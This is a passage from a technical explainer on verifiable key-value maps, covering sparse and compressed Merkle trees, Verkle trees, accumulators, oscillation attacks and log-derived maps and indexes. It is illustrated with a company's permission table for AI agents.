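Hashing also spreads the keys evenly, which the estimate of log₂ N + 0.33 depends on. *AlDBaran* (2025), a design for committing to the state of a blockchain, hashes its keys to keep its sparse Merkle tree balanced. Without hashing, names that begin alike would cluster in one part of the tree. Worse, anyone who can register names could deliberately lengthen another user's proofs. An attacker could register the 256 keys that each differ from the victim's key in one bit. Each of these keys falls under a different sibling on the victim's path, so the victim's proof would contain 256 hashes and take 8,224 bytes. The table would have only 257 entries, and an ordinary proof in a table of that size takes about 300 bytes.

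If the server hashes the names first, the attacker can no longer choose positions and has to search for names whose hashes share a long enough prefix with the victim's. To occupy the sibling at depth d, he needs a hash that matches the victim's in the first d − 1 bits and differs in the next, which takes about 2^d attempts. He finds names for the shallower depths during the same search. In a table of a million keys, other keys already fill about the first 20 siblings. An attacker who computes 2^60 hashes and registers about 40 names can lengthen the victim's proof to about 60 hashes, which adds only 1,280 bytes.

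It is much easier to find two names whose hashes share a long prefix than to find one that matches a particular victim's, because any pair will do. About 2^40 attempts should produce two whose hashes share 80 leading bits. But each of these names adds only one hash to the other's proof, and the pair lengthens other proofs no more than any other two names would. Laurie and Kasper describe the bad cases as hard to bring about, since they require a partial hash collision. Even an attacker who succeeds causes only a nuisance, because the victim's leaf stays in its place however many neighbours he creates, and no false value or false absence will verify.

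The drawback of hashing is that related names are no longer next to one another. In a sorted list, the single pair (20, 50) proves that keys 21 to 49 are all absent. A default hash in a sparse Merkle tree also proves that a whole range of positions is empty, but the names that would hash to those positions are unrelated. To prove that none of its agents holds a calendar permission, the company has to give a separate absence proof for each agent, and the verifier needs to know every agent's name.

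### Telling leaves, inner nodes and empty places apart

The formulas so far apply the same hash function to leaves and inner nodes, which can let someone forge an entry. Suppose that a leaf hash is the hash of the value, and that an inner hash is the hash of its two children's hashes joined together. Someone who can write to one leaf could choose two texts a and b and store H(a) followed by H(b), a 64-byte string, as the value. The leaf hash is then H(H(a), H(b)), which is also the hash of an inner node with a and b as leaves below it. A verifier who accepts a proof one step longer than usual will then accept b as a separate entry, although no update inserted it.

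Certificate logs prevent this, and the reverse confusion, by starting leaf inputs and inner inputs with different bytes, a method called domain separation. Laurie's *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, a draft of the certificate-log specification, explains that the tree needs this for second-preimage resistance, which here means that nobody who has one list of entries can feasibly construct a different list with the same root.

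Laurie and Kasper's code for the sparse tree has no domain-separation bytes. It does not need them as long as every verifier requires exactly 256 steps, because the number of steps then determines which inputs are leaves and which are inner nodes. This defence fails if a designer lets paths end early to save work, so a tree with domain separation is the safer starting point.

An empty leaf also has to differ from every value that a key can have. In Google's sample program, deleting a key writes an empty string to its leaf, and a lookup that finds an empty string reports that there is no value, so the program cannot store an empty string as a value. Al-Bassam and colleagues use 0 as the default, which suits their example, where 1 stands for an unspent payment and 0 for one that doesn't exist. If the company did the same for its spending limits, a limit of 0 dollars would have the same leaf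 as a limit that nobody ever set. A payment service that treats a missing limit as "no restriction" would then pay any amount to an agent that isn't allowed to spend anything. Melara and colleagues prevent this confusion by adding one constant to the hash input of every occupied leaf and a different constant to the input of every empty node.

### Hashes that depend on position

Melara and colleagues hash each leaf or empty node with its depth, the bits of the path that leads to it, and a random number that is the same throughout the tree, in addition to these constants. An inner node's hash covers only its two children, but these already fix its position. Each node's hash input is therefore valid in only one place in one tree.

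An attacker may not care which node he forges. If he hashes random inputs to match one particular 256-bit hash, he needs about 2^256 attempts. If he can match any of the 248 million inner hashes in a table of a million keys, he needs only about 2^228, and many epochs or directories give him further targets. Cryptographers call this the multi-instance setting. Including the node's position and the tree's random number in the hash input makes each attempt count against only one target, so the attacker again needs about 2^256 attempts.

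For a 256-bit hash function the difference matters little in practice, since 2^228 attempts are also out of reach. A dishonest operator can instead look for two different leaves with the same hash, which takes only about 2^128 attempts because it may choose both. Melara and colleagues therefore require a hash of at least 2t bits for t bits of security, and use positions and random numbers to prevent a collision search from covering many places at once. These positions and random numbers matter more in a design that shortens its hashes to save space, because it has less security margin to lose.

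Hashes that depend on position are hard to combine with default hashes. If every empty leaf has its own hash, so does every empty subtree, and the formula E(i+1) = H(E(i), E(i)) no longer applies. A large empty subtree has too many leaves for the server to compute its root from them. Melara and colleagues avoid the problem by treating an empty subtree as one node and hashing its position directly. The client knows the path of the key she asked about, so she can compute these hashes herself, and the server can still leave them out of the proof. A sparse Merkle tree can also keep its list of default hashes by including the position only in occupied nodes and using one constant for the whole tree. The constant makes the list different for each tree, but computing it still takes only 257 hash operations.

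The operator must also decide how often to change the random number. If it stays the same across epochs, an attacker can search for collisions against all those versions of the tree at once. Choosing a new number for each epoch prevents this, but Melara and colleagues point out that it also changes every node in the tree. In a full sparse tree of a million keys, this would raise the server's work for an epoch with a single new permission from 256 hashes to 248 million. The auditor could also no longer check an update simply by computing the old and new roots from the same siblings.

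## Compressed trees, wider trees and the limits on cost

To check a proof that a key is present in a sparse Merkle tree of a million keys, a client computes 256 hashes, although only about 20 of the siblings on the path are non-default. Most of the path runs through a part of the tree that contains no other keys. Path compression removes such stretches, which produces a prefix tree. The bits of a key still determine its path, but the path ends as soon as no other key shares it.

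### Leaving out empty stretches

*Jellyfish Merkle Tree* (Gao, Hu and Wu, 2021) describes two replacements that account for most of the compression. One placeholder, written □ here, replaces every empty subtree, whatever its height. A single leaf replaces each subtree that contains only one key.

After entry 5 of the company's log, the table holds the archive permission under 0011 and the procurement limit under 1011. These keys differ in their first bit, so each is alone in its half of the tree, and both leaves move up to just below the root. A leaf's position no longer determines its whole key, so the leaf hash has to cover the key as well as the value. The root is H(R, P), where R and P are now the leaf hashes of the archive permission and the procurement limit.

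Suppose the company also gives the research agent a mail permission with the key 0001 and the leaf hash M. This key shares two bits with 0011, so the tree needs two more inner nodes to separate them:

n00 = H(M, R)

n0 = H(n00, □)

root = H(n0, P)

In a table of N random keys, the average leaf depth is log₂ N + 1.33. With a million keys, a client therefore hashes about 21 times instead of 256 to check a key that is present. The proof hardly shrinks, because the bitmap had already removed the default hashes.

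The node n0 has only one child, so a designer could also leave it out and attach n00 directly to the root. This saves little when the keys are random. The average leaf has 21.3 siblings on its path, and 20.3 of them are non-default, so removing every single-child node shortens the average path by one hash.

### Two forms of absence proof

The search for a missing key can end at an empty place. When the mail permission is in the table, the calendar permission 0110 belongs to the right of n00, where the tree has only a placeholder. The server sends n00 and P. The calendar service computes H(n00, □) and hashes the result with P. If this gives the root, the scheduling agent has no calendar permission.

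More often the search ends at the leaf of another key. In the table without the mail permission, the path of 0110 goes left at the root and reaches the leaf of 0011. If 0110 had a value, that leaf would be further down, since the two keys would share the left half. The server can therefore prove that 0110 is absent by showing the sibling P and the leaf of 0011, which consists of the key and the hash of its value. In a large table of random keys, about 72 percent of absence proofs (a fraction 1/(2 ln 2)) take this form.

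*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft internet standard for directories of encryption keys, distinguishes the same two endings. So does the path-proof code of NOMT, a database for blockchain state (docs.rs, *path proof.rs*).

A proof that relies on another key's leaf requires more checks. In outline, the verifier in docs.rs' *jmt 0.12.0*, an open-source library for Gao and colleagues' tree, works as follows:

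```
verify_absent(root, key, leaf, siblings):
    if there are more than 256 siblings: reject
    if the proof contains a leaf:
        if leaf.key = key: reject
        if key and leaf.key share fewer leading bits
           than there are siblings: reject
        h = the leaf hash of leaf.key and leaf.value_hash
    else:
        h = □
    for each sibling, from the bottom up:
        hash h with the sibling, on the side that
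        the bit of key at this depth determines
    accept if h = root
```

If the verifier did not check that the two keys differ, the server could show the leaf of 0011 as proof that 0011 is absent. The verifier also compares the leading bits to check that the leaf lies on the requested key's path. A leaf with d siblings is at depth d, so the search for the requested key can end there only if both keys begin with the same d bits.

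If a verifier took the left and right turns from the leaf's key and omitted this test, the server could send her the leaf of 1011 with its correct sibling R. She would compute the correct root and conclude that 0011 is absent. The server could use any leaf in the table this way to convince her that any other key is absent. The library takes the turns from the requested key, so this leaf would already give the wrong root. For the library, the test is a second safeguard, which rejects trees where the server has put a leaf on the wrong path.

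Since paths now vary in length, the tree also needs domain separation. In the code on docs.rs, the input of a leaf hash begins with "JMT::LeafNode" and that of an inner hash with "JMT::IntrnalNode". Every compatible verifier has to use these exact labels, including the misspelling in the second. With them, value binding holds as before, provided nobody can find an input that hashes to the placeholder.

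### A shortcut that goes wrong

A post on Ethereum's research forum, *An optimized compacted sparse merkle tree without pre-calculated hashes*, reduces hashing further. It gives every empty subtree the hash 0 and, when one child is 0, passes the other child's hash up unchanged, so only nodes with two non-empty children need a hash operation.

The post points out that under this rule, a leaf next to an empty place gives the same result whether it is on the left or the right. If leaf hashes covered only values, a table with "read" under 0110 would have the same root as one with "read" under 0011. The post fixes this by including the key in the leaf hash.

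That distinguishes the two tables, but it does not by itself make absence proofs safe. Suppose the root H(R, P) commits to the archive permission under 0011, but the server claims that leaf 0011 is empty and that its sibling, leaf 0010, has the hash R. Combining 0 with R gives R, and the empty siblings at the next two heights leave it unchanged. The last step gives H(R, P), the correct root. The verifier accepts the absence of a permission that is in the table, because the hashes do not record the height at which R belongs.

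Gao and colleagues' tree avoids this because every step of a path requires a hash, even beside an empty place, and H(R, □) differs from R. A design that skips steps can store the skipped bits instead. In *Compact Sparse Merkle Trees*, each node records the prefix that all keys below it share. A lookup can stop at the first node whose prefix doesn't match the requested key, because the mismatch shows that the key is absent. A proof can give each node's height instead of its prefix, because the verifier can reconstruct the prefix from the requested key and the height. A false prefix leads to a different root.

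### Changes move leaves

In an uncompressed tree, an auditor can check a change by computing the old and new roots from the same siblings. Compression complicates this because a change can move other leaves. When entry 6 of the log restores the calendar permission at key 0110, with W as its leaf hash, the left half of the tree has two keys again. The leaf of 0011 therefore moves down one level, and the new root is H(H(R, W), P). The auditor can compute this root from W and the earlier absence proof for 0110, because the leaf shown in that proof becomes the new leaf's sibling.

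When entry 7 deletes the permission, the leaf of 0011 has to move back up. An inner node in its place would have stayed where it was. The auditor can't tell from a bare hash whether a sibling is a leaf or an inner node, so the docs.rs library's proofs include the siblings' type and contents. Moving the leaf up also keeps the root independent of the tree's history. McMillion and Linker's tree follows the same rule, and after a deletion it is identical to one that never contained the key.

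### Sixteen children per node

A database that stores a binary tree node by node needs about 30 reads to find one of a billion keys. Ethereum's Merkle Patricia tree, which holds the blockchain's accounts and contract data, takes keys four bits at a time, so each branch node has 16 slots for children and about eight levels are enough for a billion keys. Where all keys below a point share a run of bits, an extension node stores the run and replaces the chain of single-child nodes. An absence proof can also end at an extension node whose bits differ from the corresponding bits of the requested key.

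The hash of a branch node covers all 16 slots. To prove one child, the server must send the hashes of up to 15 others, or 480 bytes per level. Gao and colleagues keep the 16-way nodes for storage but compute the hashes as if each node were a small binary tree of four levels. A proof then needs four sibling hashes per node, or 128 bytes, and has the same form as a proof from a binary tree. The server still reads the database only once for every four binary levels.

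They also dropped extension nodes. Two random keys in a large tree rarely share many more bits after the other keys have branched off, so an extension node would seldom replace many nodes. Without extension nodes, the tree has only internal nodes and leaves, and the code has fewer places for bugs.

Gao and colleagues also change how the database looks up nodes. They file each node under the version of the tree that created it, followed by the bits of the path to it, whereas many designs file it under its hash. With a billion 256-bit keys, this label averages about 12 bytes, 8 for the version and 4 for the path, compared with 32 for a hash.

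Putting the version first also saves disk work. Diem, the Facebook blockchain for which Gao and colleagues designed the tree, stored its data in RocksDB, a database that keeps records in sorted files and regularly merges them, a process called compaction. Hashes are random, so new nodes labeled by hash would be scattered across the sorted order, and the database would have to rewrite old data to fit them in. Labels that begin with an increasing version number always go at the end. Gao and colleagues report that this makes compaction unnecessary and saves more than 90 percent of disk operations and bandwidth compared with hash labels. They give this result in a single sentence, without describing the machine or the amount of data, so it is weak evidence of how fast the tree would be elsewhere.

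An update leaves the old nodes in place and writes new ones only along the changed paths, about m log n nodes for m changes among n leaves. The server can still answer queries about earlier versions until it deletes their nodes. Wider nodes make each write larger. Eight new nodes with up to 16 child hashes each contain up to 4 kB of hashes, while 30 binary nodes contain less than 2 kB. Gao and colleagues chose 16 children per node as a compromise between the number of reads and the volume of writes.

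Malvai and colleagues consider a fair empirical comparison of the speed of such designs infeasible at present, because many older schemes have no maintained implementation and the newer ones assume different threats, workloads and interfaces. The only cross-system benchmark they know of, VeriBench, is about database integrity and covers six implementations.

### Verkle trees

A tree with 256 children per node has fewer levels than one with 16. But in an ordinary hash tree, wider nodes make the proof longer, because the verifier needs all the siblings at each level to recompute the parent's hash. A Verkle tree (from "vector" and "Merkle") replaces that hash with a vector commitment, a short commitment to a list that lets the server prove one item without sending the others.

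One widely used vector commitment represents the list as a polynomial. For a node with 256 children, the server takes the polynomial φ of degree at most 255 for which φ(i) is the value v_i of child i. In a Verkle tree, that value is a hash of the child's own commitment. The node's commitment is

C = g^φ(α)

where g generates a suitable group of points on an elliptic curve and α is a secret number that nobody should know. The server can compute C without α because the public parameters contain g^α, g^(α²) and so on up to the 255th power.

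To prove the value of child i, the server computes

ψ(x) = (φ(x) − v_i) / (x − i)

and sends the witness w = g^ψ(α). The division leaves no remainder only if φ(i) really equals v_i. The verifier checks the relation between the two polynomials at the hidden point α:

e(C · g^(−v_i), g) = e(w, g^α · g^(−i))

Here e is a pairing, a function that takes two group elements and in effect multiplies their hidden exponents. Neither the witness nor the check grows with the number of children.

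A table of 2^30 keys, about a billion, needs 30 levels in a full binary tree and 4 in a tree of width 256. The following figures exclude keys and values, and the last row assumes a common curve whose points take 48 bytes. The client already has the root commitment, so a proof contains the other three commitments and four witnesses.

| Tree with 2^30 keys | Nodes the server reads | Proof contains | Proof size |
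|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30 | 30 hashes | 960 bytes |
| 16-way storage with binary hashing, as in Jellyfish | 8 | 30 hashes | 960 bytes |
| 16-way hashing, as in Ethereum's Patricia tree | 8 | up to 120 hashes | up to 3,840 bytes |
| 256-way hashing | 4 | up to 1,020 hashes | up to 32,640 bytes |
| 256-way vector commitments (Verkle) | 4 | 7 curve points | 336 bytes |

The shorter proofs require more computation. A pairing takes on the order of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, while hashing two child hashes takes less than a microsecond. Updates also take more computation. For a Verkle tree of width v with N keys, Malvai and colleagues put the lookup time at log_v N and the time to update k keys at k · v · log_v N. With v = 256 and N = 2^30, one update takes about 960 operations on group elements, whereas a binary tree needs about 30 hashes.

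The tree also depends on more assumptions. A hash tree needs only a collision-resistant hash function, but the polynomial commitment also requires certain problems in the group to be hard, in particular computing α from g^α. Anyone who knew α could prove any value for any child. *Dynamic Merkle B-tree with Efficient Proofs* (2020), which uses these commitments at width 256 in a self-balancing sorted tree, relies on a trusted or distributed authority to generate the parameters once. Everyone who uses the tree has to believe that no copy of α survives. Some vector commitments need no secret setup, but they still depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

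A large quantum computer would break both kinds, because Shor's algorithm computes discrete logarithms efficiently. Its owner could recover α from the public parameters and then open old commitments to new values. Known quantum algorithms also speed up the search for hash collisions, but not enough to make it practical for a 256-bit hash. For evidence that must remain reliable for decades, such as the signed loan agreements that concerned Buldas and colleagues, a binary hash tree is the safer choice even though its proofs are about three times as long. Malvai and colleagues observe that practitioners generally prefer schemes with fewer and better-studied assumptions anyway.

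### Accumulators

An RSA accumulator goes further and does without the tree. The server assigns a prime number to each entry, and the commitment to the set with the primes p₁ to p_N is

A = g^(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)

modulo a large number whose factors nobody knows. To prove that the entry with prime p is present, the server sends w, which is g raised to the product of all the other primes, and the client checks that w^p = A. For an absent entry, p does not divide the product u of the primes in the set, so there are whole numbers a and b with a·u + b·p = 1. The server sends a and g^b, and the client checks that A^a · (g^b)^p = g. These proofs rest on the strong RSA assumption, which says roughly that nobody can extract roots modulo this number without knowing its factors. Shor's algorithm would find the factors. Other accumulators use pairings and have similar costs.

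Adding an entry takes one exponentiation, regardless of the size of the table. But computing a witness from scratch involves all the other entries, so a lookup takes linear time. The server can spread this work by answering lookups in batches. In VeRSA, a dictionary that combines RSA with pairings, the server's average time per lookup is N/m + log m if it answers m lookups together.

A plain accumulator commits to a set rather than a dictionary, so a server can add both "procurement limit, 800" and "procurement limit, 2,000" and prove each of them. VeRSA attaches a version number to each key and has clients check that the number rises with every update.

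Constant-size proofs can also be larger than those of a hash tree. *Dynamic Merkle B-tree with Efficient Proofs* gives the size of an RSA accumulator's proofs as about 1.5 kB. A binary hash tree's proofs take only 960 bytes for a billion keys and would reach 1.5 kB only at around 2^47 keys.

### How much cheaper a lookup could be

Malvai and colleagues surveyed more than thirty schemes and found that lookups and updates either both take logarithmic time, or one takes constant time and the other linear time. A few schemes are slower by further logarithmic factors. Trusting a single writer does not make a scheme faster, since several designs without any trusted party perform equally well. Storage is a smaller problem because it grows only in proportion to the number of keys and the length of their history. SNARKs can keep proof size and client work constant, but they give the server more to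 compute.

The extremes are easy to construct. An append-only log adds an entry in roughly constant time but needs linear time for a lookup. A server that stores a complete proof for every key can answer immediately, but one update changes the proofs for all other keys, because each contains a sibling hash that covers the changed key.

The division is less strict than it sounds, at least by the survey's own formula for Verkle trees. If the width v is the square root of N, the tree has two levels, so a lookup takes constant time and an update takes about 2√N operations, which is far less than linear. For a billion keys, however, each node would have 32,768 children and each update would take about 65,000 operations, so few operators would want this design.

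Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Their subject is the memory checker, the theorists' tool for detecting faults in a large untrusted memory. They count how many memory locations a read or a write has to access. As an authenticated dictionary can serve as a memory checker, Malvai and colleagues apply the bounds to dictionaries:

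- If one of the two operations accesses only a constant number of locations, the other must access at least n^c for some constant c > 0.
- If one operation accesses asymptotically fewer than log n / log log n locations, the other must access more than any fixed power of log n.

Boyle and colleagues also constructed memory checkers that match these bounds. The bounds limit growth rates but not constant factors, so a design like Jellyfish can still cut disk reads to a quarter by storing four levels together.

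Malvai and colleagues leave open whether a dictionary can have lookups that grow more slowly than log N and updates that take no more than logarithmic time. A Verkle tree of width log N meets the first requirement, with lookups that take log N / log log N, but misses the second because its updates take (log N)² / log log N. The second bound rules out lookups that grow more slowly than log N / log log N, because updates would then take longer than any power of log N. For a billion keys, log N is 30 and log N / log log N is about 6, so even the best possible answer would improve lookups by a factor of about five, before counting the work in each step.

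## Building the map from an append-only log

A root hash commits to the table at one epoch, but its proofs don't show whether that table follows correctly from the previous one. Google solves this by deriving the map from a log, which supplies the missing history.

### Why two map checkpoints are hard to compare

A client of a log keeps the latest checkpoint it has accepted, which transparency.dev calls its golden checkpoint. It replaces this with a newer checkpoint only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The check takes little work because a log may change only by growing at the end.

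The company's table has no such restriction. The company raises and lowers limits, and grants and revokes permissions, for good reasons. Any table may legitimately follow any other, so nobody can tell from two root hashes alone whether somebody tampered with a value in between.

A stricter map would allow new keys but no changes or deletions. A checkpoint would then be consistent with an earlier one if its table contained every row of the earlier table. Even this would take a lot of work to check. The client can copy both tables, rebuild both trees and compare the rows, or she can verify a proof for each new key, which takes on the order of M log N hashes for M new keys in a map of N keys. If a map of a billion keys has gained a million, the proofs take up to 30 million hashes, compared with at most 31 in a consistency proof for a log of a billion entries. transparency.dev considers this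 too much work for phones and other small devices.

The lack of an efficient check also makes split views easier to hide. Suppose a log's operator shows two clients logs that are identical except that one ends in G and the other in T. The operator must then maintain both logs for as long as both clients remain, because each client will reject a checkpoint that extends the other's log, and a single mistake exposes the operator. Clients of a map make no such check, so an operator can show them different tables today and the same table tomorrow, without having to maintain the split.

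### The oscillation attack

Laurie and Kasper described the resulting attack in their 2012 note on certificate revocation. A dishonest server marks a revoked certificate as valid, shows the new root to its victim, and then marks the certificate as revoked again.

The same attack works on the scheduling agent's calendar permission. After entry 5, the permission's leaf at 0110 is empty, and everyone has the root r = H(n0, n1). The server sets the leaf to "write", although nobody has restored the permission. The root becomes r′ = H(c, n1), where c is the new hash of the left half.

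| Step | Value at 0110 | Root | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | r | everyone |
| 2 | "write" | r′ | the calendar service only |
| 3 | none | r | everyone |

The calendar service receives a correct update proof from r to r′, looks up the permission, verifies the answer and accepts the meeting. The server then empties the leaf and sends a correct update proof from r′ back to r. The root of a sparse Merkle tree depends only on the current table, so the calendar service and the security team have identical roots again and find nothing wrong if they compare them a minute later.

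*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) named this the oscillation attack and defined it as a game. The server faces two clients, one that makes simple lookups of a key and one that audits the key's whole history. The server wins if both clients accept its proofs even though the first has seen a value missing from the second's history.

Laurie and Kasper propose recording every change of root in an append-only log and having clients reject any root that isn't in it. The calendar service would then accept r′ only if the security team could see it too. They note that a map needs this only if it allows deletions or changes to existing values. In a map that allows neither, the server could not remove a false permission, so the security team would find it at its next lookup.

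The log entry for r′ is only a hash, however, so the security team has to look up 0110 under that root to find the false value. If the team checks once a day and r′ is current for one minute, it will probably miss the attack. Somebody therefore has to check every root the operator publishes.

### Deriving the table from the log

In Google's log-derived map, anyone can check a published root because it must be the result of applying a fixed rule to the entries of a log. The operator of the map reads this input log in order and applies the rule to each entry. For the company's permissions the rule is short:

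```
apply(entry, table):
    if entry sets a permission or limit:
        table[entry.key] = entry.value
    if entry revokes a permission:
        delete table[entry.key]
```

The operator starts with an empty map and replays the six entries. In the table below, b is the hash of the subtree for keys beginning with 01 when 0110 holds "write", and n1(v) is the hash of the right half of the tree when the procurement limit is v.

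| Entry | Operation | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set 1011 to 500 | E(3) | n1(500) |
| 1 | Set 0110 to "write" | H(E(2), b) | n1(500) |
| 2 | Set 1011 to 2,000 | H(E(2), b) | n1(2,000) |
| 3 | Delete 0110 | E(3) | n1(2,000) |
| 4 | Set 0011 to "read" | n0 | n1(2,000) |
| 5 | Set 1011 to 800 | n0 | n1(800) |

The map root after each entry is the hash of the two halves together. After entry 5, the root is H(n0, n1(800)), which is r from the example above. Anyone who replays the same six entries gets the same root.

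The operator now signs a map checkpoint, which, according to Google, must include the log checkpoint up to which the operator has read. Here it contains the map root, the log size 6 and the log root H(h0123, h45). Without the log checkpoint, a verifier who got a different map root couldn't tell whether the operator had cheated or had read fewer entries.

Finally, the operator appends the map checkpoint to a separate log, the map checkpoint log, which publishes its own checkpoints. Different parties can run the input log, the map and the map checkpoint log. Google's example is an independent observer of Certificate Transparency who builds a map from domain names to certificates on top of someone else's log.

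To look up the procurement limit, the payment service uses a few short proofs to check that the map checkpoint log is consistent with the checkpoint the service kept from last time, that the map checkpoint is the last entry in that log, and that the limit is 800 under the map root. The service doesn't have to replay anything itself, but it relies on others to do so.

Suppose the operator still wants the calendar service to accept the meeting. It has four ways to attempt this:

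| What the operator does | How it comes to light | Who has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a map checkpoint with "write" and sends it only to the calendar service | The map checkpoint log does not contain it | The calendar service |
| Publishes that checkpoint without a matching entry in the input log | A replay gives a different root | Anyone who replays the input log |
| Adds a false grant to the input log, then a revocation | Both entries stay in the log | A monitor who knows that nobody granted the permission |
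| Shows the calendar service a different map checkpoint log | The two logs have inconsistent checkpoints | Clients who compare checkpoints, or witnesses |

Witnesses are outside parties who sign a log's checkpoint only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. A client can require several of their signatures before accepting a checkpoint.

Only the second row requires a full replay. The verifier has to compare the roots at every log size for which the operator published a map checkpoint, because the final root will be correct again if the operator has reversed a false change. She can do this in a single pass through the log and keep her copy of the table for the next revision. A mismatch is also good evidence against the operator, because the operator has signed both the false root and the log checkpoint it claims to have used, so anyone with the log and the rule can repeat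 the calculation.

Replaying the input log cannot show that an entry is true, so a monitor still has to recognise a false grant in the log. This is easier with the log than with the map alone because, according to Trillian's documentation, a map checkpoint doesn't reveal which keys exist. If the operator grants a permission to an agent the security team has never heard of, the team won't know which key to look up in the map, but it will find the grant if it reads the log.

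Verifiers can agree only if the rule is deterministic. Suppose permissions expire after 30 days. If the rule reads the computer's clock, two honest verifiers who replay the log on different days will get different roots. The rule has to take the time from the entries instead. The rule can otherwise be as complicated as the designers like. If entry 5 had recorded a cut of 1,200 dollars, the rule could subtract it from 2,000, and the payment service would still receive the value 800.

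Replaying the log is the simplest way to check a map, but the operator can also supply a succinct proof that it made each update correctly, as in the Verdict dictionary of Tzialla and colleagues.

### A correction in Google's account

Google was once less cautious about plain maps. The 2015 version of *Verifiable Data Structures* listed efficient detection of split views among the things a map's clients can do, but it also answered "No" to whether anyone can prove that a map is append-only. These claims are hard to reconcile, because clients detect a split view of a log by checking that one checkpoint extends the other.

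transparency.dev later withdrew the claim explicitly, and in the revision of May 2021 Google changed the map's answer on split views from "Yes, efficiently" to "No". This was the only answer in the paper's summary table that changed. The 2015 paper already recommended publishing all map roots in a separate log, so the correction matters mainly to anyone who had relied on a map without one.

### Building a map of a billion keys

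Google's log software, Trillian, once included an experimental map that updated a database incrementally. Google removed it and wrote a replacement that builds each revision as a batch. Each subtree is itself a Merkle tree, so many machines can build subtrees at the same time. A later stage uses the roots of these subtrees as the leaves of the upper tree.

Meiklejohn and colleagues tested this on a map of 2^30 keys, about a billion. They added 100,000 keys and changed about 1.5 million others, simulating hourly revisions with one change per user per month. An update took under 12 minutes on average, with up to 147 workers in Google's production environment. For maps of this size, transparency.dev gives a more conservative figure of about one revision every 30 minutes.

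For a small map, coordinating the workers takes longer than the hashing. A company with a few hundred agents would do better to recompute individual paths, as in the earlier examples. The batch method also delays every change until the next revision, so a revoked permission stays valid in the map until then.

Google offers little finished software for this. Its *Trillian* is in maintenance mode, with current documentation that describes only the log, and Google recommends the newer Tessera for new logs. *Verifiable Map for CT Logs* applies the batch method to certificate logs, but only as a proof of concept. Without such a map, a domain owner who wants to find all certificates for the domain must either read every certificate in the log or trust a search service.

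### A separate log for every key

Replaying an entire log is a lot of work for someone who cares about one key. Meiklejohn and colleagues also object that nobody can check whether auditors replay the log as promised. Their alternative, Mog (a "map of logs"), lets the owner of a key audit only her own part of the table.

In Mog, each key has a small log of all the values it has ever had, and the map stores the root hash of that log. The map's roots go into another log. To prove a current value, the server shows that the value is the last entry in the key's log, that the map contains the root of that log, and that the map's root is the last entry in the log of roots. In a map of a billion keys, the complete proof is 2.2 kB and a client can verify it in 46 microseconds.

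The owner can detect an oscillation only by checking her key under every map root since her last audit. The server shortens the proofs for these checks by sending only the siblings that have changed. Half of all updates affect the sibling at depth 1 on her path, a quarter affect the one at depth 2, and so on. If M keys change between two revisions, about log₂ M siblings change, however many keys the map contains.

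Publishing less often makes audits much cheaper. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured a yearly audit in a map of a billion keys, each updated once a month:

| New revision | Size of the proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Every second | 9.7 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| Every hour | 5.5 MB | 0.12 seconds |

The hourly figure agrees with the formula. With 1.5 million updates an hour, log₂ M is about 20.5, so 8,760 revisions require roughly 180,000 hashes of 32 bytes, or 5.7 MB. The owner would have to process about 13 billion entries to replay a single log of the same updates.

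This approach protects a key only in the revisions its owner checks. If she skips one, the server can put any value under her key in that revision. Replaying the log protects every key, including those whose owners never check. Replay is the better choice for the company, where one security team is responsible for all agents. Mog suits a messaging service with a billion users, each of whom knows only her own keys.

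### An index that points back into the log

The verifiable index is a newer project from the same group at Google. Its map stores no current values, only the positions of log entries, like the index at the back of a book. For the company's log it would contain:

| Key | Positions in the log |
|---|---|
| Procurement agent, spending limit | 0, 2, 5 |
| Scheduling agent, calendar permission | 1, 3 |
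| Research agent, archive permission | 4 |

The payment service looks up the spending limit, receives the list 0, 2, 5 with a proof, and fetches entry 5 from the log. The calendar service receives 1 and 3, fetches entry 3, and finds the revocation. For an agent that never had any permission, the index returns a proof of absence, so nobody has to search the whole log.

Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* (2025) describes the structure as a map between two logs. The operator reads an input log, updates the index, and writes the index's root hash to an output log, along with the input-log checkpoint used to build it. Witnesses sign the output log's checkpoints. The index's root is not signed separately, so a client can accept only a root that is in the output log.

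A client's list of positions can only grow, unlike the values in the company's permission table. The client also has more work to do, since she must add up any relative changes herself.

The proof shows that the index with this root contains exactly the list 0, 2, 5. Hutchinson, in *Verifiable Indexes for a More Usable Transparency Ecosystem*, promises users cryptographic proof that their results are complete, but this holds only if the operator built the index correctly. If the operator had left entry 5 out of the index, the payment service would receive the list 0, 2 with an equally valid proof, and it would pay the 1,500 dollars. To confirm that the index is correct, somebody has to rebuild it from the input log and compare roots. The finance department could also notice the omission, since it knows that it lowered the limit.

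### Why the rule has to be exact

An index is defined by a function called MapFn, which takes the raw bytes of one log entry and returns the hashes of all the keys under which the index should list it, if any. If the operator's MapFn and a verifier's return different results for even one unusual entry, their roots will differ even though neither has cheated.

The cases that matter are often obscure, such as malformed entries, and the function needs a defined result for them. It could list them all under one known key or leave them out, but if it crashes, the mapping stops. Transparency.dev doesn't want a program in one particular language to serve as the definition, because anyone working in another language would have to reproduce its quirks in such cases. An earlier version of Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* considered a formal specification or a language that tools can translate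 into others. The current plan is to publish the function in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, so that all parties can run the same code.

An exact rule for indexing log entries can still omit keys that people need. Trillian's documentation gives the example of a certificate for *.foo.example.co.uk. If the index lists it only under foo.example.co.uk, an owner who watches example.co.uk will never find it. Listing the certificate under its parent domains as well would solve this, but the rule must stop before the root of the domain system. The root is a parent of every name, so its list would contain the whole log.

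MapFn also receives only one entry at a time. Suppose the company logs the event "all agents in the logistics department lose calendar access". The function cannot list this entry under the scheduling agent's key, because it has no access to the earlier entry that assigned the agent to the department. The calendar service would then look up the agent, find its old permission and miss the revocation. The company can avoid this by naming every affected agent in the entry, or by requiring services to look up the department as well. A full log-derived map can handle such an entry directly, because its rule can use the table built so far.

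Mistakes of this kind are hard to fix later because MapFn stays the same for the life of an index. Transparency.dev's early drafts leave out methods for changing it.

As of September 2025, the project was experimental and kept its index in memory. Transparency.dev said the project would need to keep its index in storage before it could handle large logs such as certificate logs. An independent Rust program, siglog's *Verifiable Index (VIndex)*, has the same main parts.

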